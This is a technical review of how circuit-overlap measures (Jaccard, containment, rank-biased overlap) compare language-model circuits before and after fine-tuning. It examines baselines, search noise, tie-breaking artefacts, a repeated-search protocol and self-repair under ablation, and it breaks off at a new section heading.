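In the same example, dividing the size of the intersection by the size of the smaller set gives 1. The real circuits share 54 heads, so their Jaccard index J is 54/193, or 0.28, and the intersection divided by the smaller set is 54/72, or 0.75. The low Jaccard index mostly reflects the difference in size between the two circuits.

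In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) compared two circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B that detect arithmetic errors in different parts of a solution. One has 245 edges, the other has 53, and they share 49. The intersection divided by the size of the smaller circuit is 0.92, but the Jaccard index (J) is only 0.20. The sizes differ partly because the team kept an edge in the small circuit only if it appeared for all eight prompt templates, but kept an edge in the large one if it appeared for at least five. The team got better evidence of a common mechanism than either overlap figure by running the 49 shared edges alone, which gave a faithfulness of about 79% on one type of error and 83% on the other.

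Dividing the intersection by the size of the smaller set can overstate similarity, because a very large circuit contains much of any other. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model to edit strings and found a circuit of neurons for each operation. The largest circuit kept 39% of the model's neuron activations, so a small random circuit would score about 0.39 against it on this measure. In the same model, the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting strings scored about 0.60 against one another on this measure and had Jaccard overlaps of 0.36–0.42, but they did relatively poorly on one another's tasks.

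Both measures are symmetric, so neither shows which circuit contains the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also report directed containment, the share of each circuit that appears in the other. For box tracking, 75% of Llama-7B's circuit appears in Goat-7B's, and 31% of Goat-7B's appears in Llama-7B's.

If two sets have the same size and share a fraction s of their items, J is s/(2 − s). Sharing half gives a J of 0.33, and sharing two thirds gives 0.50. If each set has ten items, sharing seven, eight or nine gives 0.54, 0.67 or 0.82. A single head can thus change J by more than 0.1, which matters when a study's conclusion depends on a threshold.

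### Comparing whole rankings

Researchers usually select a circuit's edges or heads by cutting off a ranking, so they can also compare the full rankings. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, and some versions adjust for ties. Neither measure requires a cut-off, but both give the order of thousands of unimportant edges as much influence as the order of the leading ones.

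Rank-biased overlap emphasises the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

A_d is the fraction of items that the top d of both rankings share, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall as d increases. With p = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight.

### Choosing a baseline

Two random sets of k items from N share k²/N items on average. For the top 10 of the 672 attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B, that is about 0.15 heads, and the probability of sharing eight or more is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the sets have different sizes, the average is the product of the sizes divided by N. Random circuits of 72 and 175 heads from Llama-7B's 1,024 would share about 12 heads, well below the 54 shared by the actual circuits.

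Exceeding this baseline shows little, because few people would expect fine-tuning to reassign heads at random. Many heads and MLP layers are useful for almost any task, so two circuits can overlap heavily even if they share no task-specific components.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks within the same model. In the Gemma-2 models, it used EAP-IG to find component-level circuits, each containing the top 10% of components. The Jaccard overlap between any two tasks' circuits ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. A node overlap of 0.7 between a base and a fine-tuned model may therefore be no higher than the overlap between two unrelated tasks.

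The mathematics study by Wang, Hu and colleagues includes a similar comparison for edges. The circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, a Jaccard overlap of 0.34. The two circuits shared 357 of their top 1,000 edges, an overlap of 0.22. These tasks are related, so circuits for unrelated tasks might share fewer edges.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that two searches for the same task in the same checkpoint rarely find exactly the same edges. The overlap between checkpoints should therefore also be compared with the overlap between repeated searches of the same checkpoint.

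### Why nodes overlap more than edges

When researchers derive a circuit's nodes from its edges, a node belongs to the circuit if at least one of its edges does. Suppose a node has ten edges in the base model's circuit, and each survives fine-tuning independently with probability 0.5. The node then keeps at least one edge with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, so almost all such nodes remain even though they lose half of their edges on average.

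There are also far fewer nodes than edges. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers but 32,491 edges, because almost every component can send its output to all later ones. A circuit of a thousand edges is a small part of the graph, but it may include most of the components.

Coarser units can also make two circuits look more similar. In the anchoring experiment, Owusu and colleagues found that circuits for low and high numbers in one model shared only about two thirds of their edges, but when they added up the scores by layer, the two profiles had a correlation above 0.99. Similarity measured by head falls somewhere in between.

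High node overlap also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared most of their nodes with circuits found by exact interventions, but the EAP circuits were often less faithful.

### Edge changes in the mathematics experiments

Wang, Hu and colleagues wanted tasks on which fine-tuning made a large difference. They chose addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing number sequences, finding the least common multiple of two numbers, and evaluating linear functions. They ran most of their experiments on Pythia-1.4B and repeated the addition and subtraction test on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. For each task, they fine-tuned on 80% of the examples and used the rest to find circuits and measure accuracy.

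| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 100.0% |

The circuits were faithful even where accuracy was low, but low accuracy makes their overlap harder to interpret. The base model's circuit mostly produces wrong answers and the fine-tuned model's mostly right ones, so the two circuits would probably differ somewhat even if the fine-tuned model used the same steps to produce its answers.

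The team kept the top 5% of edges at each of 11 checkpoints, including the one before fine-tuning, and counted how many nodes and edges changed between successive checkpoints. The rate of change was two to three times higher for edges than for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning and with two alternatives to LoRA. OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models, had the highest rates. The team concludes that fine-tuning works mainly by changing edges.

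However, how nodes are counted could explain much of this difference. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads and 24 MLP layers. Counting its edges as for GPT-2 small gives about 230,000, so a 5% circuit has over 11,000, an average of about 28 entering each component. A component can lose most of its edges and still be in the circuit. If every component had about 28, the rate of node change would be close to zero, so presumably many components have only one or two edges in the circuit and leave when they lose those. Without a calculation of how much node change the observed edge change should cause, a ratio of two or three doesn't show that fine-tuning acts on connections rather than components.

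### What the change rate measures

The change rate also doesn't measure the difference between the circuits before and after fine-tuning. Its formula is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (number of changes from checkpoint t to t+1) / S₀

where n is the number of transitions and S₀ is the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit. It is the average turnover per transition. The table shows three invented histories of a circuit that always has 100 edges. There are ten transitions, and each edge that leaves or enters counts as one change.

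| History | Change rate | Jaccard overlap of first and last circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 edges alternately leave and return, swapping with the same 10 others | 20% | 1.00 |
| At every transition, 10 original edges leave for good and 10 new ones enter | 20% | 0.00 |
| At the first transition, 10 edges leave for good and 10 enter, and nothing changes afterwards | 2% | 0.82 |

The first two histories have the same change rate, although one ends with its original circuit and the other with an entirely different one. The third has a tenth of that rate but a larger lasting change than the first.

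Edges with scores close to the cut-off may well behave like those in the first history. Small fluctuations can move them in and out of the circuit at each checkpoint, and every crossing adds to the change rate. A node with several edges is less likely to move in and out, which would raise the edge rate relative to the node rate even if fine-tuning had no lasting effect on the circuit.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also mapped the circuits before and after fine-tuning. They found that new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mainly in the middle layers, and early layers changed little. Reporting the Jaccard overlap of the first and last circuits, separately for nodes and edges, would show how much lasting change there was.

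They also found that turnover fell as accuracy rose, and interpreted this as the circuit converging. That seems right as a description, but any measure of change will usually fall as the weights change less during training.

In a further experiment, the team gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers with the most edge change. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this version reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they enlarged the matrices in five random layers and 78.4% for uniform LoRA with slightly more trainable weights. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2%, 81.7% and 83.4%. Extra capacity therefore seems to help more in layers with large edge changes. But choosing the layers with the most node change, or the middle layers, might have worked as well. The team also used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers on most tasks, which could account for part of the gain if the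 random layers did not get the same increase.

### Instruction tuning and conflicting facts

*Rewired or Gated?* applies overlap measures to another kind of fine-tuning, instruction tuning. Each prompt makes a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence without its last word. A model can follow the prompt and answer "basketball", or rely on memory and answer "soccer". The paper compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 764 such prompts (870 for Gemma). Both versions of a model received the same tokens, with no chat template.

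The experimenters asked whether tuning "rewires" the circuit, so that largely different heads matter, or "gates" it, so that the same heads matter to a different degree. They fixed their decision rule in advance. Node overlap above 0.6 is high and counts as gating if behaviour also changed substantially, while node overlap below 0.3 is low and counts as rewiring. Edge overlap, with the same thresholds, only determines the type of gating, which is "strict gating" if edge overlap is high and gating with rewired edges if it is low.

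They ranked heads by a first-order estimate of each head's effect on the logit difference between the two answers, and ranked edges with EAP-IG. The node figures below average two overlaps, one for the ten heads that most favour the prompt's answer and one for the ten that most favour the answer from memory. The edge figures use the top 50 edges.

| Model | Follows the false statement, base → tuned | Node overlap | Edge overlap | Verdict |
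|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 | Strict gating |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 | Gating, edges ambiguous |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 | Gating, edges ambiguous |

Qwen's node overlap only just reaches the threshold. Its two versions share eight of the ten prompt-favouring heads but seven of the ten memory-favouring ones. If they had shared one head fewer on either list, the average would have fallen below 0.6. All these overlaps are far above chance. (Some of the paper's p-values for nodes are too small, apparently because they leave out the observed overlap itself, but the corrected values are still below 10⁻¹¹.)

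Other evidence also supports gating. Only two or three heads in each family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory, and the median depth of the most important heads shifted by at most two layers.

A second set of prompts embeds the false statement in a longer, more persuasive passage, which both versions of each model nearly always believe. In Gemma, tuning lowered the rate of belief by only half a percentage point on these prompts, compared with 50 points on the short ones. Yet the overlap of the top ten heads was lower for the long prompts (0.67) than for the short ones (0.82). In Llama, the overlap was 0.67 for both sets. Tuning can apparently change behaviour a lot without this showing up in the top ten, where one or two heads may differ even when behaviour barely changes.

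### How the cut-off changes the result

Edge overlap in *Rewired or Gated?* depends strongly on how many edges each list contains.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Among the top 10 edges, each pair shares eight, and all three overlaps count as high. Qwen's overlap falls to 0.35 among the top 100, where its two versions share 52 edges. One likely reason is that the highest-ranked edges differ clearly in score, while those around rank 100 are nearly tied, so a small change in scores can reorder them. Overlap must eventually rise again as the lists grow, because two lists that contain every edge are identical.

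The paper states that all three models would be "low" if overlap were measured at the top 1,000, but by its own threshold of 0.3 they would all be ambiguous. None of the models reaches the threshold for rewired edges at any of these cut-offs.

Node overlap also depends on the cut-off. With all heads ranked together by the size of their scores, Qwen's overlap on the short prompts was 0.82 for the top 10 and 0.54 for the top 20. The top-20 overlap is below the threshold for gating.

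Fixing the cut-off in advance, as this study did, stops researchers from choosing one that suits their conclusion. The cut-off may still be wrong, so the whole curve is worth reporting.

Measures that compare whole rankings also give conflicting results. For edges, Kendall's τ is 0.66 in Llama, 0.70 in Qwen and 0.67 in Gemma, so Qwen's two versions agree slightly better than the others. Rank-biased overlap is 0.83 in Llama and Gemma but 0.53 in Qwen, so by this measure Qwen's two versions agree much less. Edges also look more stable than heads by this measure in Llama and Gemma, where the figures for heads are 0.76 and 0.80.

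An edge that drops out of the top 50 may still affect the answer. In Qwen, 72 edges appear in at least one of the two top-50 lists, and 44 of them appear in only one. But 65 of the 72 have the same sign in both versions, so at least 37 of the 44 still push the answer in the same direction. This looks more like a change in the strength of existing connections than the formation of new ones.

### Suppressing the heads

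The researchers also tested whether the heads they identified cause the behaviour. They replaced the outputs of the top five prompt-favouring heads with their means and measured how often each model still followed the false statement.

| Model | Base model, before | Change (points) | Tuned model, before | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | −31 | 26.3% | −10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | −41 | 22.0% | −12 |
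| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | −83 | 36.9% | −34 |

Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. The selected heads therefore matter in every model, which overlap alone couldn't show.

The effects are much smaller in the tuned models, but those models followed the false statement less often to begin with. Qwen's rate, for example, started at 64.5% in the base model and 22% in the tuned one, so it had less room to fall after tuning. As a share of the starting rate, the drop is 46% in base Llama and 38% in tuned Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. On this measure, the heads are nearly as important after tuning as before. On a log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the effects in the tuned models are only about half as large as in the base models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these heads still matter after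 tuning, but it can't show exactly how much less they matter.

The result for the memory-favouring heads also suggests that the size of a drop or rise depends partly on how far the rate can still move. In Gemma, suppressing five of these heads raised the rate by 10 points in the base model, where it was already at 87%, and by 25 points in the tuned model. In both Llama models, the rise was no larger than the most extreme result from ten random sets of heads.

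### Should nodes or edges decide?

*Rewired or Gated?* uses node overlap to judge whether a circuit has changed, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues treat edge changes as the sign of a new circuit. The stable nodes they found would count against rewiring under the node-overlap standard, however much the edges changed.

One reason to compare nodes rather than edges is that researchers usually steer or ablate whole heads, so they need to know whether the same heads still matter. Another is that edge lists are sensitive to small changes unrelated to fine-tuning. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task in the same model and found average Jaccard overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 for the top 5% of edges. The edge overlaps for Llama, Qwen and Gemma all fall in this range, so instruction tuning may have changed the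 edges no more than rewording the task would.

Low edge overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two models differ, because nearly separate circuits can come from a single checkpoint. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small by penalising the search for reusing edges, which an ordinary search wouldn't do. They found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04, compared with about 46 shared edges expected by chance. Both circuits gave the correct name on every prompt.

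The argument for comparing edges is that two different algorithms can use the same heads. If circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their components, high node overlap can't rule out a new algorithm, and a rule that relies on it will rarely detect rewiring. Edges better describe how information flows. Differences in edges also matter in practice, since some of the sparse circuits that Owusu and colleagues transferred between base and tuned models worked poorly even though the two models' circuits shared about 65% of their edges.

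Using the same thresholds for both levels makes little sense, because nodes and edges have such different baselines. A fairer comparison would place each overlap on a scale from the overlap of different tasks to that of repeated searches in one checkpoint:

(observed − different tasks) / (repeated searches − different tasks)

Suppose node overlap is 0.75 between checkpoints, 0.70 between tasks and 0.90 between repeated searches, and the corresponding edge overlaps are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.45. The adjusted overlap is then 0.25 for nodes and 0.80 for edges. The edges are almost as similar between checkpoints as between repeated searches of one checkpoint, while the nodes are only slightly more similar than those of two different tasks. From the raw overlaps alone, fine-tuning would appear to have kept the nodes and changed the edges.

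## How much do circuits differ when the model stays the same?

In the anchoring study by Owusu and colleagues, the circuits of the base and instruction-tuned models had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47–0.49. Whether that is low depends on how much the circuits found by two searches of the same checkpoint overlap.

Suppose each search returns 1,000 edges, and the overlap (intersection over union) between the base and fine-tuned circuits is 0.5, so they share 667 edges. If two searches in the base model also overlap by only 0.5, and so do two searches in the fine-tuned model, the comparison provides no evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit, because rerunning the search on the same model also replaces a third of the edges. If repeated searches instead overlap by 0.9, they share 947 edges and differ in only 53. The base and fine-tuned circuits differ in 333, so about 280 of those differences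 need another explanation, and fine-tuning is the obvious one.

Matching the baseline doesn't prove that the two circuits are the same, though. When repeated searches differ in 333 edges, a real change in 30 edges would be hard to detect.

### New samples of prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this baseline for three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year later than a given one. For each model and task, the experimenters resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They also ran it on new datasets from the same prompt generator. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits.

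| Task | Prompts | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Resampled | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| IOI | New datasets | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Later year | Resampled | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Later year | New datasets | – | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Resampled | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | New datasets | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The last two columns show a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On the later-year task, the circuits found by resampled searches had an overlap of 0.42 within the base model and 0.33 within the tuned one. Comparing the two models by the same procedure could therefore give an overlap of 0.3 to 0.4 even if instruction tuning had changed nothing relevant to the task.

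Circuits from new datasets were more stable than circuits from resamples of the original dataset. This is odd because a new dataset contains prompts that the original lacked, so it should change the circuit at least as much as a resample of the same size. The paper suggests that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. But the resampled circuits were also much worse. On the IOI task, those from the Llama base model gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two conditions therefore probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of prompts. A baseline is only useful if it comes from the same procedure as the comparison between checkpoints.

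Circuits vary between samples because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect with exact patching, and often more than the average with EAP. Averaging over n prompts divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 100 prompts the average score would have an error of about 5% for exact patching and 10% or more for EAP. The scores of edges near the cut-off can easily differ by less than that, in which case chance partly determines which of them enter the circuit.

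### New settings

The search settings add further variation. The experiment on the later-year task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits by varying the resampling, the attribution method, the patch type, the way scores were combined across prompts and the rule for pruning edges. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. Of those, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. The paper states that seven appeared in over 80%, but its list of the most frequent edges contains only four above that level.

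The searches all drew on the same 1.4% of the graph, so they clearly weren't picking edges at random. They differed mostly in which of those edges they included. An edge's presence in one circuit and absence from another is therefore weak evidence that the edge is new after fine-tuning. The claim is more convincing if the edge appears in nearly all repeated searches of the fine-tuned model and almost none of the base model's.

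Settings can have an extreme effect on small circuits. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven configurations gave IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and their overlap with the most central of the seven ranged from 0.07 to 1.00. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits had 16 to 25 edges, the overlap was never below 0.53. A researcher who used different settings for the base and fine-tuned models could mistake the effect of the settings for the effect of training.

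*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of the resampled results in the table, only the 1.00 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

### Different versions of one task

Rewording the prompts may also change the circuit, because a model may process different versions of a task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* built 32 versions of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the rule that determines the answer. For example, an IOI sentence could involve three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. The study used GPT-2 small and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each version of a task that a model could do reasonably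 well, the researchers found a circuit with EAP-IG, then tested it on the other versions. They counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness fell by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

| Result for a pair of versions | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs, although the model's weights were identical throughout. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. It was about the same whether one or both circuits transferred, and only 0.1 lower when neither did.

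The box-tracking task shows how the choice of prompts could affect a comparison between checkpoints. In Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenters found separate circuits for questions about each object in the list, from the first to the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60–0.76, but the first and eighth overlapped by only 0.41. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

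Suppose a base model answers correctly mainly when the question is about early objects, and its fine-tuned version answers correctly for all positions. If a researcher searches for a circuit in each checkpoint using only the prompts that checkpoint answers correctly, the two searches use different mixtures of positions. The circuits found could then differ even if both checkpoints process every prompt in the same way. Using the same mixture for both checkpoints avoids this.

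A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it combines several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on box tracking, and the box-tracking circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks had 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on box tracking. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were in only the arithmetic circuit, 55% were in only the box-tracking circuit, and 2% were in neither.

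Repeated samples of the same kind of prompt are therefore the right baseline for noise in the search. Overlap between the circuits found for different versions of a task is instead useful for testing whether fine-tuning changes the circuit more than changing the prompts does.

### Several circuits that all work

Some searches start from random values, so they can return different circuits even with the same prompts and settings. Chen and colleagues used this kind of search to find the nearly separate IOI circuits, adding a penalty for reused edges. The search learns a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small that keeps the circuit small and its answers correct when all other edges are set to zero. With the same penalty, edge overlap between pairs of accurate circuits was 4% to 11% across nine tasks, including IOI. Node overlap was much higher, partly because the search limited the number of edges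 but not the number of nodes.

These pairs show how different two working circuits can be, not how different they usually are, because the search penalized overlap. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 IOI searches without the penalty, changing only the random starting values, and these are a fairer guide to the usual difference. The circuits averaged 987 edges and almost 100% accuracy. Only 20 edges appeared in all of them, but that figure overstates the disagreement, since an edge with an 80% chance of selection in each search would appear in all 20 only about 1% of the time. The total number of different edges is a better measure. The searches selected 6,560, so each edge appeared in only three of the 20 circuits on average. Low overlap is thus common with this search even without the penalty.

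Other methods varied less. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, and its result depends on the order in which it tests attention heads within a layer. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask, was more stable when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, a stricter target that fewer circuits meet. The lowest overlap between any two of its IOI circuits was then 0.34, compared with 0.06 when the circuit only had to favour the correct name.

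The low-overlap IOI circuits don't fully support Chen and colleagues' claim that several distinct mechanisms for the same task are active in the model at once. When the team removed one circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46%, although almost all of the other circuit was still there. If the two were independent, the remaining one should have kept the model accurate. It may have failed because removing the first circuit also removed the 96 edges they share, or each circuit may work only when the rest of the network is silenced.

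Their smallest circuit suggests that silencing the rest of the model can create a new method of solving the task. It has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so it attends equally to every earlier token and can only use how often each name occurs, not where. Wang and colleagues found that this head is one of two that push against the correct name in the full model. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it will lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", and so favour the right answer. The full model, however, relies heavily on the names' positions.

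Low overlap between two checkpoints' circuits could therefore come from the search finding different circuits that both checkpoints contain. Circuit transfer can help test this. If each checkpoint's circuit works equally well in the other, low overlap is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

### Tied scores

Overlap can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows this with transformers trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In a simple task, the model receives proofs of p and q and has to prove "p and q". In a compositional task, it has to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r. The names and irrelevant premises vary at random, but the rules stay fixed, so differences between circuits can't come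 from a change in the task.

They extracted three kinds of circuit from each model:

- The core circuit contains attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserve the model's prediction when the other candidates are ablated.
- The extended support graph comes from a similar search, but it also includes the parts that read from and write to the residual stream, and the heads' queries, keys and values.
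- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks components and keeps the smallest number, among those tested, that holds the model's loss below a set limit.

The main comparison is between a dense model and a sparse one in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. Across tasks and kinds of circuit, the ten highest-scoring attention heads in the two models overlapped by 0.67 on average. But a head's score was the number of selected connections that passed through it, so many heads tied, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03, though the circuits and scores were unchanged.

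For example, suppose we list the top ten heads in each model. Four heads stand out in each, none of them shared, and hundreds of others tie for the remaining six places. Breaking ties by lowest head number puts the same six heads in both lists. The lists then share six of 14 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.43 that comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

A significance test did not reveal the problem. Random lists drawn from the heads in the original lists overlapped by only 0.20 on average, and the observed 0.67 was far outside their range (p < 0.001). The test correctly showed that the agreement wasn't due to chance, but it came from the way the heads were numbered.

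Sheng and Fu also grouped edges by layer, component type and role in the simple and compositional tasks. The top ten groups in the dense and sparse models had an overlap of 0.16, about the same as random lists that favoured high-scoring groups (0.155). In a separate analysis that scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off, the top heads had an overlap of 0.006, also close to chance.

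None of these figures measures the effect of fine-tuning, because the dense and sparse models were trained separately. Models with the same sparsity but different random seeds were also trained separately, and their edge-group overlaps were 0.36–0.55. The relevant figures for a within-checkpoint baseline are the edge-group overlaps of 0.78–0.80 between repeated extractions from a single checkpoint.

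Even that overlap is weak evidence that the extraction was repeatable. In the 75%-sparse model, random lists of the same size had an overlap of 0.75–0.77, as would happen if the ten groups were chosen from only 11 or 12. The order of the groups did agree better than chance, so the extraction was repeatable to some extent.

Agreement about a circuit's size is even weaker evidence. The fraction of components in the core circuit differed by at most 0.01 on average between repeated extractions, but Sheng and Fu point out that two circuits of the same size can contain different components.

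### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

These results suggest repeating the whole search in both checkpoints, instead of comparing one circuit from each:

1. Before looking at any overlaps, fix the graph, attribution method, type of ablation, circuit size and rule for breaking ties. Also fix how large a difference will count as a change.
2. Build one pool of prompts for both checkpoints and divide it into separate samples, each with the same mixture of prompt types.
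3. Search for a circuit in both checkpoints on every sample. If the search involves randomness, use a new seed each time.
4. Calculate the overlap for pairs of circuits from the base model, pairs from the fine-tuned model, and pairs with one from each. Compare only circuits from different samples.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference between the within-checkpoint and cross-checkpoint overlaps.

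The restriction in step 4 matters because two searches on the same prompts share some sampling noise. If the cross-checkpoint pairs used the same prompts and the within-checkpoint pairs used different ones, the checkpoints would look more alike than they are.

With 20 samples, there are 190 pairs within each checkpoint and 380 between them, but these pairs are not independent, because every circuit appears in many of them. Treating them as independent would make the interval much too narrow. A simple solution is to resample the 20 prompt samples, keeping both circuits from each sample together, and recalculate all the averages each time. (Pairs that compare a circuit with a copy of itself have to be left out.)

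The two checkpoints may also differ in how repeatable their circuits are. If all circuits have the same size, the following ratio allows for this:

r = S_bf / √(S_bb · S_ff)

S_bb is the average number of edges shared by two circuits from the base model, S_ff is the same average for the fine-tuned model, and S_bf is the average when one circuit comes from each model. If each edge is equally likely to be selected in both models, r is 1 apart from sampling error. It falls as the selection probabilities diverge.

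For example, suppose each circuit has 100 edges. On average, two circuits from the base model share 80 edges, two from the fine-tuned model share 45, and one from each model share 48. The corresponding Jaccard overlaps are about 0.67, 0.29 and 0.32. Most of the apparent change between the models, from 0.67 to 0.32, comes from unstable searches in the fine-tuned model, whose own circuits overlap by only 0.29. The ratio r, which takes both models' baselines into account, is 48/60, or 0.8.

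A researcher might decide in advance to report a change only if the whole interval for r lies below 0.9. *Rewired or Gated?* uses raw overlaps, for which the same threshold could be strict for one model and lenient for another.

If the interval includes 1 but is wide, the experiment hasn't shown that the circuit stayed the same. More prompts would reduce the noise, as would replacing first-order scores with exact patching for edges near the cut-off. The analysis is also worth repeating at a few other circuit sizes and with a second type of ablation.

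## How does self-repair distort ablation comparisons?

Even a perfectly repeatable ablation can distort a comparison of two checkpoints, because later components may compensate for it more in one than in the other. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit in both the base and the fine-tuned model. When we ablate it, later components restore 1.5 in the base model but only 0.5 in the fine-tuned one, so the logit falls by 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned one. The head looks three times as important after fine-tuning, although its own contribution hasn't changed.

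The opposite error is just as easy to make. If fine-tuning doubles a head's contribution but also strengthens the backup, ablation can make the head look less important than before.

| Example | Direct effect | Restored by later components | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the backup changed: base | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the backup changed: fine-tuned | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Head and backup both grew: base | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
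| Head and backup both grew: fine-tuned | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

This compensation is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In the first row, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

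Total effects alone don't show whether fine-tuning changed the head or changed how the rest of the model responds to its removal. In *Rewired or Gated?*, for example, suppressing heads had smaller effects in the instruction-tuned models, and stronger self-repair is one possible reason.

### Evidence for compensation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. They ablated one layer at a time, using replacement values from 15 other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and on most prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention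 layers hardly changed.

Dropout disables random parts of a network at each training step, which might teach it to cope with missing components. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. Many heads in later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, two checkpoints tested on a small set of prompts could differ in self-repair by chance.

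### Backup heads, suppression and normalisation

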